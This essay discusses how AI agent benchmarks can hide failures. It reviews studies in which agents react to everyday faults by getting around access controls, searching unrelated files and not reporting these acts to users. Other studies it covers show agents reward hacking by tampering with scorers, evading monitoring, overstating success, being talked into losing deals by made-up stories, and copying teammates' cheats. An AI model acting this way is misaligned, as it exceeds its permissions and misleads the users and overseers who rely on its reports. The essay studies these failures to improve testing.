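*Agent Meltdowns*, by Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), shows how much a change in conditions can matter. In many agent benchmarks, every task is possible and the tools work. Jha and colleagues instead gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated an everyday fault, such as a missing file, a web page that would not load or a refused permission. A "meltdown" is unsafe behaviour in response to such a fault, with no attacker involved.

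Meltdowns of medium or high severity occurred in 1,297 of 2,000 runs, or 65%. Agents searched through unrelated files, got around access controls and contacted strangers. In half of the meltdowns, they did not report the unsafe behaviour to the user.

The 65% applies only to runs with a fault. If one task in 50 meets such a fault, the fault would make the agent melt down in about 1.3% of all tasks, and a benchmark without faults would miss these failures. If an office's network breaks down for a day, its meltdown rate could rise towards 65%, much like when use shifts into the block in case A.

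Jha and colleagues sorted the meltdowns into 13 behaviours and compared them across faults. The results for agents running on GPT-5 suggest a predictable pattern. When a file was missing, these agents opened files outside the task in 53 of 72 runs, compared with only 3 of 72 when a software package was missing.

The software around the model also made a large difference. After a failed web request, OpenAI's Codex agent made false or unsupported claims in 80 of 120 runs, while three other agents using the same model did so in at most two runs each. A tester who blamed only the model would therefore have missed the part of the flaw that came from the software.

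Across the experiments, agents that explored more in response to a fault also tended to behave unsafely more often. An over-applied rule such as "keep trying until the task is done" could plausibly cause both, but the evidence is only a correlation. The experiments were a stress test rather than an adversarial search, because the researchers chose the faults by type and did not search for the worst ones.

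#### Rankings that do not carry over

People often use average scores to choose between models, but changing the task can change the ranking. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested five language models in a grid game with hidden rules, unreliable observations and conditions that changed during play. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest success rate on the smallest grid (50%) and the largest (38%). On the middle-sized grid, its success rate was 28%, compared with 42% for Gemini 3 Flash.

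Each figure comes from 50 games, so the standard error is about 6 or 7 percentage points and chance could explain some of the reordering. The ranking also depended on the measure, as GPT-5 mini never had the highest success rate, but on all three grids it took the fewest steps in the games it won.

### What an average over scenarios can hide

Several recent tests measure how often agents cheat by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest reported rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

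An average cheating rate of 8% could mean that a model cheats in about one in 12 runs of every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. In the second case, a customer whose work resembles those two scenarios would have an agent that always cheats, while most other customers would see no cheating. Customers therefore need the results for each scenario.

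Even those results would be uncertain for rare failures. Faisal writes that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If a model never cheats in five runs of one variant, the tester can be 95% confident only that it cheats on that variant less than 45% of the time.

Gray Swan wrote the scenarios in advance, so this benchmark is not an adversarial search. Faisal lists three types of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. These types describe what the agents did, and each could have several causes.

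Cheating also appears too common in other measurements to count as a rare failure. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on models from two developers, 475 times each. Every model cheated, at rates such as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. CyberScoop reports that the rate was unrelated to a model's capability and that the researchers suspect that training methods are responsible. The results are consistent with a shared habit from similar training, but similar rates do not prove a shared cause.

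*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. By the rule of three, a random sample of 150 sessions would have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour this frequent. Recognising the case is harder, because a reviewer may well mistake an agent that overstates its success for one that succeeded.

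### What a search adds

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues chose opponents to make the agent fail. Their agents haggled over coffee beans that the seller valued at 4 dollars each and the buyer at 8, so any price in between left both better off. When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000 rounds, neither side made a losing deal.

The researchers then had a language model write about 30,000 bargaining strategies, using 2,500 Wikipedia articles as inspiration. One buyer, for example, claimed that an international treaty limited the price of coffee. When buyers used such strategies, GPT-5 as the seller accepted a loss in 0.5% of rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

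GPT-5 made no losing deals in 1,000 rounds with ordinary buyers, so by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that it makes them in fewer than 0.3% of such rounds. The rate was higher against buyers from a different distribution.

The 0.5% is an average, so it may understate what an attacker could achieve. If each of the 30,000 strategies ran equally often, 150 of them might work every time, or each might work once in 200 attempts. In the first case, an attacker who found one of the 150 could keep using it. Huang, Payne and colleagues suspect that the strategies work because safety training covers only tricks that fool people, and that a helpful model goes along with an unfamiliar story. They did not break the losses down by cause to check this.

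Gray Swan also runs an Arena, in which people compete to make models break their rules. This is an adversarial search, because participants can learn from each attempt. In the November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. If attempts were independent, then by the rule of three, 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of breaking even the most resistant model at least once.

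### Does cheating generalise and spread?

If cheating comes from a general rule, cheating on a harmless task should predict cheating on a serious one. Cawley (2026) quotes this view in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, a report on the new cheating tests. Experiments that train models to cheat give it some support. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models trained to cheat where it did little harm then cheated much more where it did serious harm.

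The effect varies between models, however. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained two models on examples of cheating and tested them with 13 new types of exploit. The models were similarly able to cheat, each finding about 35% of the exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. Both studies created the habit on purpose, so they show that cheating can generalise but don't show that the cheating in ordinary tests comes from one rule.

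Agents that work together can also pick up a failure from one another, which an average over separate runs would miss. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

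The copies in the unit-square example fail together only if they face similar conditions. Agents that read one another's work create those conditions, because one agent's cheat becomes part of the next agent's input. To find out how often such a group will fail, a tester therefore has to test the whole group and include some runs in which one member has already cheated.
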